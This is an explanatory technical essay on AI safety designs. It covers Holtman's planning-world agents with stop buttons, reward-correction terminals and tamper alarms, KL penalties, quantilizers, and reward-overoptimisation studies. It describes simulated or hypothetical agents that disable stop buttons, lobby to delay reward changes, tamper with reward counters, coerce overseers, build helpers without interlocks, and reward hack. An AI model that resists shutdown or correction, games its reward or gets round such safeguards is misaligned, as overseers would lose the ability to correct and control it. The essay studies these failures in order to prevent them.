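Without fines, the waiver appears to earn 12 from any customer, so the agent sends it to everyone. It now treats both types equally, but quiet customers are no better off and vocal customers have lost their protection. If there are equal numbers of each type, average harm rises from 5 to 9, and the company's average profit falls from 7.5 to 6.5. Adding the filter makes the agent stall everyone instead, because stalling appears to earn 9.

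In the last row, the agent plans on a different false assumption, that every customer is vocal. The threat of a fine then protects the quiet customers too. It even protects the timid customers for whom Holtman's hundredfold fine failed, because the agent ignores differences in readiness to complain. This costs the company 5 units of profit per quiet customer, and it works only while the expected fine for sending vocal customers the waiver is large enough. If that fine fell from 9 to below 7, the agent would send the waiver to everybody.

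Designers could also make the agent plan for an average customer. With equal numbers of each type, the expected fine for a waiver would be 5.5 and its net profit 6.5, so the agent would give everyone the waiver, again treating customers equally but badly. Holtman notes a similar difficulty in research on fairness, where "ignoring gender" has several technical definitions that can imply conflicting moral judgements. He would prefer that stakeholders, rather than engineers, choose between them.

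A company that can't edit its agent's world model could instead leave fines out of the profit figure used as the reward. Holtman regards the resulting agent as a maximiser with an incorrect model of how to make a profit. He also warns that the regulator may have effects beyond fines. Suppose vocal customers also write bad reviews, which cost the company 8 in lost sales after a waiver and 5 after stalling. The waiver would then earn 4 from a vocal customer, less than the 5 from a partial refund, and the unequal treatment would return. Holtman replies that markets can tolerate some gaming and that the edit doesn't need to remove all of it.

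None of these edits gives the agent a reason to avoid harm. The company could add a penalty for harm, but if the agent plans without accounting for fines, the penalty's weight must exceed 0.875 for everyone to get the partial refund, compared with 0.625 if it accounts for them.

### A stop button that the plan ignores

The method works better when the designers want the agent to leave something alone. Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory for ten steps, making 10 paperclips per step, and its operators will press a stop button after the third step. The agent could use its first step to disable the button instead of making paperclips. If it plans with an accurate model, it disables the button, because it expects to make 90 paperclips that way and only 30 otherwise. In Holtman's planning world, pressing the button doesn't stop the agent, so the agent expects to make 100 paperclips if it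 leaves the button alone and 90 if it disables it. It therefore leaves the button alone, and the operators stop it after 30 paperclips.

In the real world, Holtman's agent has a mode, which is either "go" or "stop". In "go" mode it performs the planned action, and in "stop" mode it does nothing. Three safety interlocks, or automatic stopping mechanisms, can switch it permanently to "stop":

$$\text{the button is pressed}\quad\text{or}\quad t>T_{\max}\quad\text{or}\quad U_p>U_{\max}$$

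The time limit, *T*<sub>max</sub>, protects people if something incapacitates the overseers. *U*<sub>p</sub> is the expected discounted reward of the best plan in the planning world. Holtman treats it as a measure of the agent's power, following the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who equated power with the ability to achieve goals. If *U*<sub>p</sub> suddenly rises above its limit, the agent may be gaining power faster than people can oversee it, so the interlock stops it.

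The planning world contains no mode, so none of these interlocks affects the agent's plans. The agent can still know about the button and may correctly predict that somebody will press it tomorrow, but this prediction doesn't change what the agent expects to be able to do afterwards. The design is therefore more robust than hiding the button, which would fail once the agent discovered it. It also differs from Nayebi's ranked objectives, which reward an assistant for deferring to people.

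With Holtman's stop button, the designers draw the part of the graph that would contain the mode, so no one has to find the idea of being switched off inside a learned model. A forum post, *Stop button*, proposes another causal solution that requires more of the model, which must be modular enough for someone to identify a variable that represents whether a human wants to press the button.

### Letting people replace the reward function

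Designers can also use a planning world to keep a reward function open to correction. Holtman imagines owners who want an agent to maximise human happiness and first reward it for the number of smiling people. When they discover that this rewards drug-induced smiles, they use an input terminal to enter a better reward function.

Such a terminal is dangerous if the agent's plans include its own future inputs. Suppose the agent can use a step either to make 10 paperclips or to enter a new reward function that always returns 10<sup>10000</sup>. Entering the new function gives no reward in the current step but an enormous reward in the next, so the agent does it. If people guard the terminal, even a 1% chance of defeating them would make a fight worthwhile for the agent.

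Holtman's solution is to use the current reward function to score every step of the plan. If *i*<sub>t</sub> is the reward function that the terminal supplies at step *t*, and *x*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the rest of the world, the unsafe and safer agents maximise

$$\text{unsafe: }\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\, i_t(x_t,x_{t+1})\right]\qquad\qquad \text{safer: }\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\, i_0(x_t,x_{t+1})\right]$$

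The safer agent would lose 10 paperclips by entering a new function and would gain nothing. If the owners enter one, it becomes *i*<sub>0</sub> at the next decision, and the agent starts to follow it.

Researchers call this approach current-reward-function optimisation. The agent judges futures by the reward function it has now, even if it expects to have another one later. This removes the incentive to switch to an easier reward function, but on its own it can create an incentive to prevent any change. If an agent is rewarded for making paperclips and expects to be reassigned to making staples, it can predict that it will make fewer paperclips afterwards. Holtman therefore also deletes the arrows from the terminal to the agent's future actions. The agent then plans as if it will keep making paperclips whatever the owners enter, so it gains nothing by resisting them.

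With path-specific objectives, the designers similarly exclude some causal paths, and the agent scores its actions only by the effects that reach its reward along other paths. It assumes that events on an excluded path unfold as they would after some default action.

In the complaint example, the company could forbid the path through the customer's report. With the full refund as the default, the agent would assume that there are no fines and send everyone the waiver. With the waiver as the default, it would assume a fine of 2 for a quiet customer and 9 for a vocal one, whichever reply it sent. A fixed fine doesn't change which reply earns the most, so everyone would still get the waiver. Path-specific objectives suit cases where the problem is the agent's influence over something, such as the people who write its reward function. But here, the waiver harms customers while earning money by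 a permitted path.

### Simulations in a car factory

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, had already simulated an agent that behaves in the same way as the safer terminal agent. That version kept an accurate world model and added a balancing term to the reward. Whenever people changed the reward function, the agent received

$$V_{\text{old}}(s)-V_{\text{new}}(s)$$

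where *V*(*s*) is the most discounted reward it could expect under each function. The payment exactly compensates the agent for the change, so it gains nothing by hastening or delaying it. Holtman proved that this agent always chooses the action it would choose if its reward function were never going to change. He later came to prefer planning worlds because people can see the same safety properties directly in the graph.

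In the simulation, the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, people decide they prefer electric cars and change the value of a petrol car to −2. At each step, the agent can make 10 cars of either kind, or make 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby, which delays the change by *L* steps.

An ordinary agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. With *L* at 2 or 5, it could prevent the change for the whole run by lobbying only occasionally. The agent with the balancing term never lobbied at any of the eight values of *L* tested, from 0 to 5.

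Holtman then let the people attack the petrol equipment. If the factory kept making petrol cars after the change, they concluded that the system had a fault and disabled the equipment, normally after three steps. The safer agent now lobbied when *L* was between 0.4 and 0.8. It always obeyed the new reward function once the change took effect, so the attack never happened in the real factory. But the balancing term depends on an imagined future in which the agent ignores the change and the people attack. Delaying the change also delays the imagined attack, which can make lobbying worthwhile.

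With *L* at 1 or more, the lobbying stopped again, and Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer worked better for the most powerful agents. They probably stopped because they could wait until after the change to put off the imagined attack. The result is only partly reassuring, because lobbying appeared as *L* rose from 0.3 to 0.4, so more power first made the agent less safe. The simulated agents also had perfect knowledge of a very simple world, and the results can't show where a real system would fall on this scale.

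### The cost of planning on a false assumption

An agent that ignores coming changes also fails to prepare for them. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to a government agency that keeps awarding subsidies under an old policy until a new one takes effect. The blindness is meant to keep the agent from trying to influence those changes. Managers often tell a project team to assume that nobody will cancel the project or change its goals for a similar reason, so that the team doesn't spend its budget on lobbying the managers.

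In one simulation, the agent could pause production for a step to build equipment that would raise its output of petrol cars from 10 to 16 per step. When this option arose just before the switch to electric cars, the agent built the equipment and never used it. An ordinary agent built it only if it could make up the lost production before the switch.

In another simulation, the equipment for electric cars would break beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent maintained it at step 3. At step 3 the agent was planning to make petrol cars forever, so it skipped the maintenance. After the change it made electric cars for three steps, until the equipment broke, and then did nothing for the rest of the run. Holtman restored the maintenance by adding a penalty of 10,000 for losing the ability to make electric cars. He also suggests penalising the loss of many different abilities, which resembles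 attainable utility preservation but aims to keep the agent's own equipment flexible.

An agent that never plans for being stopped could also cause accidents. For example, it might start a chemical process that is dangerous to leave half finished. Holtman mentions a partial remedy, in which the agent follows a prepared shutdown procedure instead of doing nothing. That procedure would have to handle whatever the agent was doing when somebody pressed the button.

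### Indirect reasons to interfere

In the planning world, pressing the button has no direct effect on the agent, but the agent may still have indirect reasons to control it. Holtman describes an agent that considers threatening people to make them produce paperclips. The people in its planning world are models of real people, so they believe that the button works. They may be more likely to give in to threats if the agent has already blocked their access to the button. Disabling the button would then be a useful first step, even though it can't stop the planned actions.

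If the model predicts that overseers will always reach the button first, the agent has no reason to try. If it predicts that the agent would probably win, the expected reward may exceed *U*<sub>max</sub>, in which case the power interlock stops the agent before it acts. The danger is in intermediate cases, where coercion looks worthwhile but the expected reward stays below the limit.

The agent may also value the physical parts of the safety equipment. Although the terminal agent is indifferent to the signal from its terminal, it could dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a cheaper supply of scrap nearby.

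Tampering with the reward sensor is a more serious problem. If the agent earns reward for the number that a paperclip counter sends it, it can try to make the counter send a huge number. Holtman's answer is to cap the reward per step at *M*, for example 5,000 paperclips, and to place alarms around the counter and the agent's computer:

$$R=\min(M,\text{count})-\beta B\cdot\text{breach}$$

Here *B* is the largest discounted total that the capped reward allows, and "breach" is 1 if an alarm has gone off and 0 otherwise. Suppose a plan to tamper has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm. The plan can gain at most *B*, but with β = 200 the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200*B* = 2*B*, so the agent has no reason to try it.

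A very large penalty might lead the agent to spend resources on fortifying the alarmed areas, which could endanger bystanders. Holtman therefore suggests a honeypot, a button that gives slightly more reward than any tampering could and has weaker penalties around it. An agent that finds a way past the alarms should go to this button first. Pressing it triggers a real shutdown that the planning world doesn't include.

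The agent might also build other agents to help with its task. These helpers would probably have no interlocks, because adding interlocks would not increase the reward in the planning world. The power interlock may stop the main agent before it finishes building a powerful helper, but it doesn't stop a helper that is already running. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved. He recommends combining several of these measures, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail at once, and doesn't claim that any of them removes all risk.

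### Whether the learned model can undo the distortion

A learned model might restore the connection that the designers cut. If the records contain only actions that the agent's own computer chose, the model could predict the next state by simulating that computer's choice instead of using the action supplied by the planner. The simulated computer might stop when somebody presses the button, and the planning world would then again include the effects of a shutdown.

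Holtman replies that such a model has not learned properly. He requires it to be approximately right about every combination of state and action, including combinations that never occurred. Occasional random actions help because they produce records that don't match a simulation of the agent's usual behaviour. A preference for simpler models also helps, because predicting from the action itself is simpler than simulating a computer. He expects these measures to usually work, given enough data, but they don't guarantee success. An ordinary mistake in the model could also create an incentive to protect the button, for example if the model wrongly predicted that pressing it would blow up the factory.

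Removing the regulator is harder than removing the agent's mode, because the regulator is part of the environment that the agent learns about. If the agent planned without fines but kept learning from real profits, it would find that waivers to vocal customers earned much less than expected. It might then attribute the shortfall to, for example, an unexplained cost of dealing with assertive people, and the unequal treatment would return. Holtman's separation of learning from planning helps prevent this. The agent learns from accurate records, and software edits the model each time the agent plans, so the missing fines do not appear as an unexplained loss during learning.

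Planning with a deliberately incorrect world model requires a model that software can edit. Holtman cites work by Kusner and colleagues on counterfactual fairness, which showed how to edit a learned model automatically if its knowledge takes the form of a causal graph. In 2021 Holtman said that reliably editing a deep neural network, for example to make it mistake a wooden floor for lava, was an open research problem. His own designs avoid the problem by placing the whole network inside a graph and changing only the graph. This works for a mode or a reward signal that the designers defined, but not for a regulator that is represented only inside the network.

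A planning world can also require predictions about situations that the agent has never observed. Holtman gives the example of an oracle, a system that only answers questions about the future. He has it plan for a world in which its users always see a blank screen, so that it doesn't choose answers that make themselves come true. But its real users always see an answer, so it has no records of what people do without one. An earlier design by Armstrong and O'Rorke supplies the missing data by withholding some answers at random. Customers might also behave differently in a market without its regulator, but a company has no comparable way to observe such a market.

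### How much a capable agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result that limits designers' ability to keep an agent from learning about the regulator or the stop button. They considered agents that receive goals such as "reach this state, then that one, then a third". If an agent succeeds almost as often as possible at a sufficiently varied set of such goals, its choices alone are enough to recover an accurate model of its environment. The result holds however developers built or trained the agent, so it covers systems with no separate world model.

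The proof uses questions with two possible answers. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and sees which one it pursues. A competent agent tends to pursue the one more likely to succeed, so its choice carries information about the probabilities. By varying the alternatives, the researcher can estimate the probability *P* of any transition from one state to another. If *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal, and the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

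$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of 101 steps, this gives an error of at most about 0.07 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A very capable agent may therefore know nothing about some rare events. If the regulator issued a fine in one of every hundred cases involving a quiet customer, the agent might not need to know about those fines.

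The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe and reach all of them, and that the rules never change. Real markets satisfy none of these conditions exactly. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover any useful information about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals to be reached in the next step. The complaint agent makes one choice per case, so the theorem gives no reason to think the agent must understand the regulator. It would give more reason to think so of an agent that manages customers over months and can pursue many different goals.

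To be good at goals that depend on fines, such an agent would have to know how fines arise, so designers who want to keep that knowledge out must accept an agent that is bad at those goals. Holtman's planner has the same weakness in a narrower form. It acts as if fines didn't exist, so it is bad at avoiding them, but its learned model still contains the accurate knowledge. The theorem shows that competent behaviour requires knowledge, so it doesn't limit how much an agent may know without using.

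### Changing what a trained network knows

Most language-model agents have no separate world model to edit, so their developers would have to change the network itself. They could attempt this in three main ways. They can train the network on documents containing a falsehood, for example that the regulator has closed. They can use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge. Or they can filter information about the regulator out of the data before the initial training.

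All of these change what the network knows in every situation, whereas Holtman's edit affects only its plans. If a customer asked where to complain, Holtman's agent could give the regulator's address, because its learned model is still accurate. The company would use the other methods to protect customers from one kind of mistreatment, but an agent with an implanted false belief would tell this customer that the regulator had closed, and an agent that had never heard of the regulator, or had forgotten it, couldn't help.

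The agent can also regain the missing knowledge. A customer might mention the regulator in a message, or the agent might find it in a web search. Even a network that had read nothing about this regulator could guess that one exists from its knowledge of other markets. Holtman's planner can receive the same information without changing its behaviour, as long as the edit still removes fines from the planning world.

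Removing the idea of a regulator might not remove the unequal treatment, because a network trained on net profit may be responding to a customer's tone rather than to an expected fine. It could then answer every question as if the regulator had closed and still send waivers only to quiet customers. A company using any of these methods would have to test it by comparing the replies the two types of customer receive for the same complaint.

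## Keeping the maximiser close to a trusted policy

A company that can't edit its agent's world model can still keep the agent close to a base policy. If the company is satisfied with how the human clerk treats people, it can use the clerk's percentages as that policy and let the agent depart from them only when the extra profit is large enough. Then nobody has to write a rule against waivers or measure the harm they do.

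### The Kullback-Leibler penalty

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent's policy π and a base policy π<sub>0</sub>, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows when the agent often does things that the clerk rarely does. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. An agent that always gave the partial refund would be log 2 ≈ 0.7 nats from the clerk, and one that always sent the waiver would be log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

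The agent maximises its expected reward minus this divergence times a penalty strength β:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(a)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The best policy multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward. The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange to get *R*(*a*) = β log(π\*(*a*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*a*)) + β log *Z*. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

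$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, uses the formula to derive the relative probability of any two outputs. This equals their ratio under the base policy times *e* raised to their reward difference divided by β. Under the base policy, the clerk gives 50 partial refunds for every waiver, and a waiver earns 5 more reward from a quiet customer. At β = 5, the odds of a waiver over a partial refund rise by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. At β = 1, they rise by a factor of *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, and waivers outnumber partial refunds about three to one.

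| Policy for a quiet customer | Full refund | Partial refund | Stalling | Waiver | Expected profit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 40% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 4.12 | 1.13 |
| Agent, β = 5 | 24% | 55% | 18% | 3% | 4.97 | 1.90 |
| Agent, β = 1 | 0.5% | 13% | 47% | 39% | 8.35 | 6.48 |
| Agent, β = 0.5 | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 86% | 9.71 | 8.56 |

The calculation doesn't include harm, so the penalty protects customers only as far as the clerk's habits do. It also doesn't remove the unequal treatment. A vocal customer gets the waiver 0.8% of the time at β = 5 and 0.2% at β = 1.

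Developers of language models adopted this penalty for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The base policy is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each response, the training program takes the reward model's score and subtracts β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the response is than under the base policy. The reward model learned from a limited range of responses and may be badly wrong about very different ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as keeping the language model where the reward model's errors are small. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

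### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits how much likelier any action can become than it is under the trusted policy. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximiser told to win money on the stock market, which would pursue that goal even if this caused a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the actions by reward and keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the base policy. It then picks among them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. An action that survives the cut becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. If *Q* is the quantilizer's policy and *c*(*a*) is any harm that is never negative, then

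$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a\frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

Expected harm therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/*q*, even for a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure.

With *q* = 0.1, the top tenth of the clerk's replies to quiet customers consists of the waiver (1%) and stalling (9%). The quantilizer sends the waiver 10% of the time and stalls 90% of the time, for an expected profit of 8.2 and an expected harm of 6.3. The bound on expected harm is ten times the clerk's 1.13, or 11.3. The quantilizer's expected harm is lower than the bound because part of the clerk's comes from partial refunds, which the quantilizer never gives.

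The bound is useless in this case because no reply does more than 9 units of harm. It is more informative about rare disasters. If the clerk causes a disaster once in ten million cases, the quantilizer causes one at most once in a million. A limit on KL divergence is much weaker here. This quantilizer is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats from the clerk, but another policy at the same distance could cause the disaster in about 17% of cases and otherwise behave exactly like the clerk.

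According to the forum post *When to use quantilization*, the method makes sense when designers may have left some possible failures out of the reward, but not mistakes that the people they are copying often make. If designers know nothing about the missing harms except that they are never negative, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result.

MIRI names the choice of base policy and repeated decisions as weak points. A quantilizer can't find a good reply that the clerk would never give. And if it makes each decision separately, a sequence of *T* choices can become up to (1/*q*)<sup>*T*</sup> times as likely. For *q* = 0.1, that is up to a million times as likely after six decisions.

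### How far optimisation can go before it backfires

How far a policy can safely move from the trusted one depends on how good the reward is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

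The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves had simple shapes:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, not the penalty strength. Best-of-*n* means drawing *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

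In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that a curve of the same form fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model.

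Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL budget, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

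$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

This form explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results. They also derived it from a simplified model in which each response's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve. The safe budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the budget requires roughly squaring that number, for example from a thousand to a million.

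### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. With such errors, for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

The policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time and produces an extremely high-scoring response just often enough to raise the average. Suppose that, under the base policy, the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*<sup>3</sup>. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds more than 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.15 nats. Producing a reward above a million once in 100,000 responses also adds more than 10, with a divergence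 of about 0.0003 nats. The formula for the best penalised policy does not apply here because *Z* is infinite.

If true value has light tails, these enormous rewards are almost entirely error. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while the true value stays no better than the base policy's. But Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty makes the agent's true value grow without limit if true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

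They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses generated by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. A search for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased divergence from the trusted policy by 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. Some tests on random text were ambiguous, but overall the models appeared light-tailed.

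The disaster therefore seems unlikely with reward models of this kind, and it cannot happen when the reward has an upper limit, as in training that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Kwa and colleagues add that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, so their reassuring theorem may not apply either. They think the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

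### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

The example assumes that the clerk's exact percentages are known. A real company would have to train a network to predict what the clerk would do, then penalise departures from those predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that replacing the clerk with a predictive network undermines the penalty.

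Training makes the imitator give reasonable probability to whatever the clerk does, but doesn't ensure that it gives almost none to things the clerk would never do. In an unfamiliar situation, where it is unclear what the clerk would do, a careful imitator should give some probability to many kinds of behaviour. A maximiser can pick whichever of these brings the most reward and incur only a moderate penalty.

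Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, ξ, that considers every computable explanation of the clerk's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Write *K*(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that specifies *x*. Suppose an event *E* happens for the first time, after a history *h*. For any value *v* below the best achievable, there is a policy π that achieves more than *v* under the utility function *U* and satisfies

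$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\frac{d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)}{\log 2}$$

The constant *d* covers a small amount of code for searching through plans. The limit applies to the agent's whole remaining run, however long, and doesn't depend on how well the clerk behaved.

The proof starts from any program that explains the clerk's past behaviour. Adding a few lines gives a second program that predicts the same behaviour until *E* happens and reward maximisation afterwards. Because *E* has never happened, the records fit both programs equally well. The imitator must therefore give the altered program some weight, and it gives more weight if the extra lines are shorter. For the complaint agent, *E* could be the first complaint the company ever receives in Icelandic. The imitator assigns some probability to the clerk becoming a ruthless profit maximiser from that moment, so the agent can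 become one while diverging from the imitator by a fixed amount.

More data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for a similar effect in a language model, using Mixtral-8x7B both as the base policy and to play a student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

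The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each time. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching better than that of the agent with a 20-nat budget in 88.7% of comparisons.

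A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than one would expect from its budget. The experiment supports the claim that a maximiser can switch an imitator into a simple, unhuman pattern using only a small budget. It does not test the theorem, which assumes an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and a teacher's silence is far less serious than a catastrophe.

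### Penalties on the situations an agent reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defend staying close to a base policy but measure closeness differently. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true reward falls below the base policy's.

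They compare how often each policy takes each action in each state, the same frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues used as coordinates. With μ for these frequencies, *J* for expected reward, σ for the standard deviation under the base policy, and a tilde for the proxy, their theorem states that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

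The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average under π of μ<sub>π</sub>/μ<sub>π₀</sub>, minus 1. It penalises behaviour that is rare under π₀ far more than KL divergence does. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

Suppose the company's true aim is net profit minus harm. For quiet customers, the full refund scores 2 on this aim, the partial refund 4, stalling 2 and the waiver 1. Across the clerk's replies, net profit correlates with this aim at 0.41, because most of the variation is between full and partial refunds. The theorem guarantees that the agent with β = 5 improves on the clerk by at least 0.06, and the actual improvement is 0.08. The theorem guarantees nothing for the agent with β = 1, whose true score is 1.87, down from the clerk's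 2.99.

For an agent that makes one decision per case, comparing situations is the same as comparing actions. Over many steps, the two comparisons can give different results. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the controller gives slightly less insulin each time, every dose is almost identical to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

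They compared the penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in four of those environments. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
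| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The fifth was a language model trained on a learned reward. It scored 16.37 before training, 9.16 with no penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty on its responses. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer who can't see the true reward would have to guess. The frequencies are also hard to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate how far they have drifted from the base policy's. The method still relies on the base policy, so if that policy comes from an imitator, the imitator's uncertainty in new situations remains a problem.

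### Pessimism and asking for help

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the clerk assigns to it, rather than an average. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help.

Suppose three explanations fit the clerk's records about equally well.

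| Explanation | Full refund | Partial refund | Stalling | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| C | 35% | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 35% | 45% | 9% | 0% |

The last row adds up to 89%, so the imitator asks for help the other 11% of the time. A maximiser with any finite KL budget relative to this imitator can never send the waiver, because the waiver has zero probability under one plausible explanation.

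If the true explanation of the clerk's behaviour is among those considered, the pessimistic probability of an action can't exceed the probability that the clerk would take it. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the clerk. Ordinary imitation doesn't guarantee this. The probability of a request for help also tends to zero over time, because the sum of its cubes is finite.

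Nobody knows how to build such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues consider a group of separately trained models a possible step, but they hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss the explanation that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass it.

Designers can apply a similar pessimism to the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lets an imaginary adversary lower an uncertain reward, subject to a penalty. For a normally distributed reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this amounts to using μ − σ²/(2β) as the reward. At β = 1, a waiver with an estimated reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 would count as only 2. This discourages the agent from exploiting the reward model's errors where its uncertainty is high, but not where its uncertainty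 is low.

### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty. That soon changed for models trained to reason on problems whose answers a program can check. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, has no KL term in its objective, and *UloRL* (2025) also omits it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the term, to let the model move further from its starting point, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a corrected version and varies its strength by subject, because a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

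The correction matters because many programs apply the penalty inaccurately. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the KL estimate in GRPO, a popular training algorithm, pushes the model in a systematically different direction from the true penalty.

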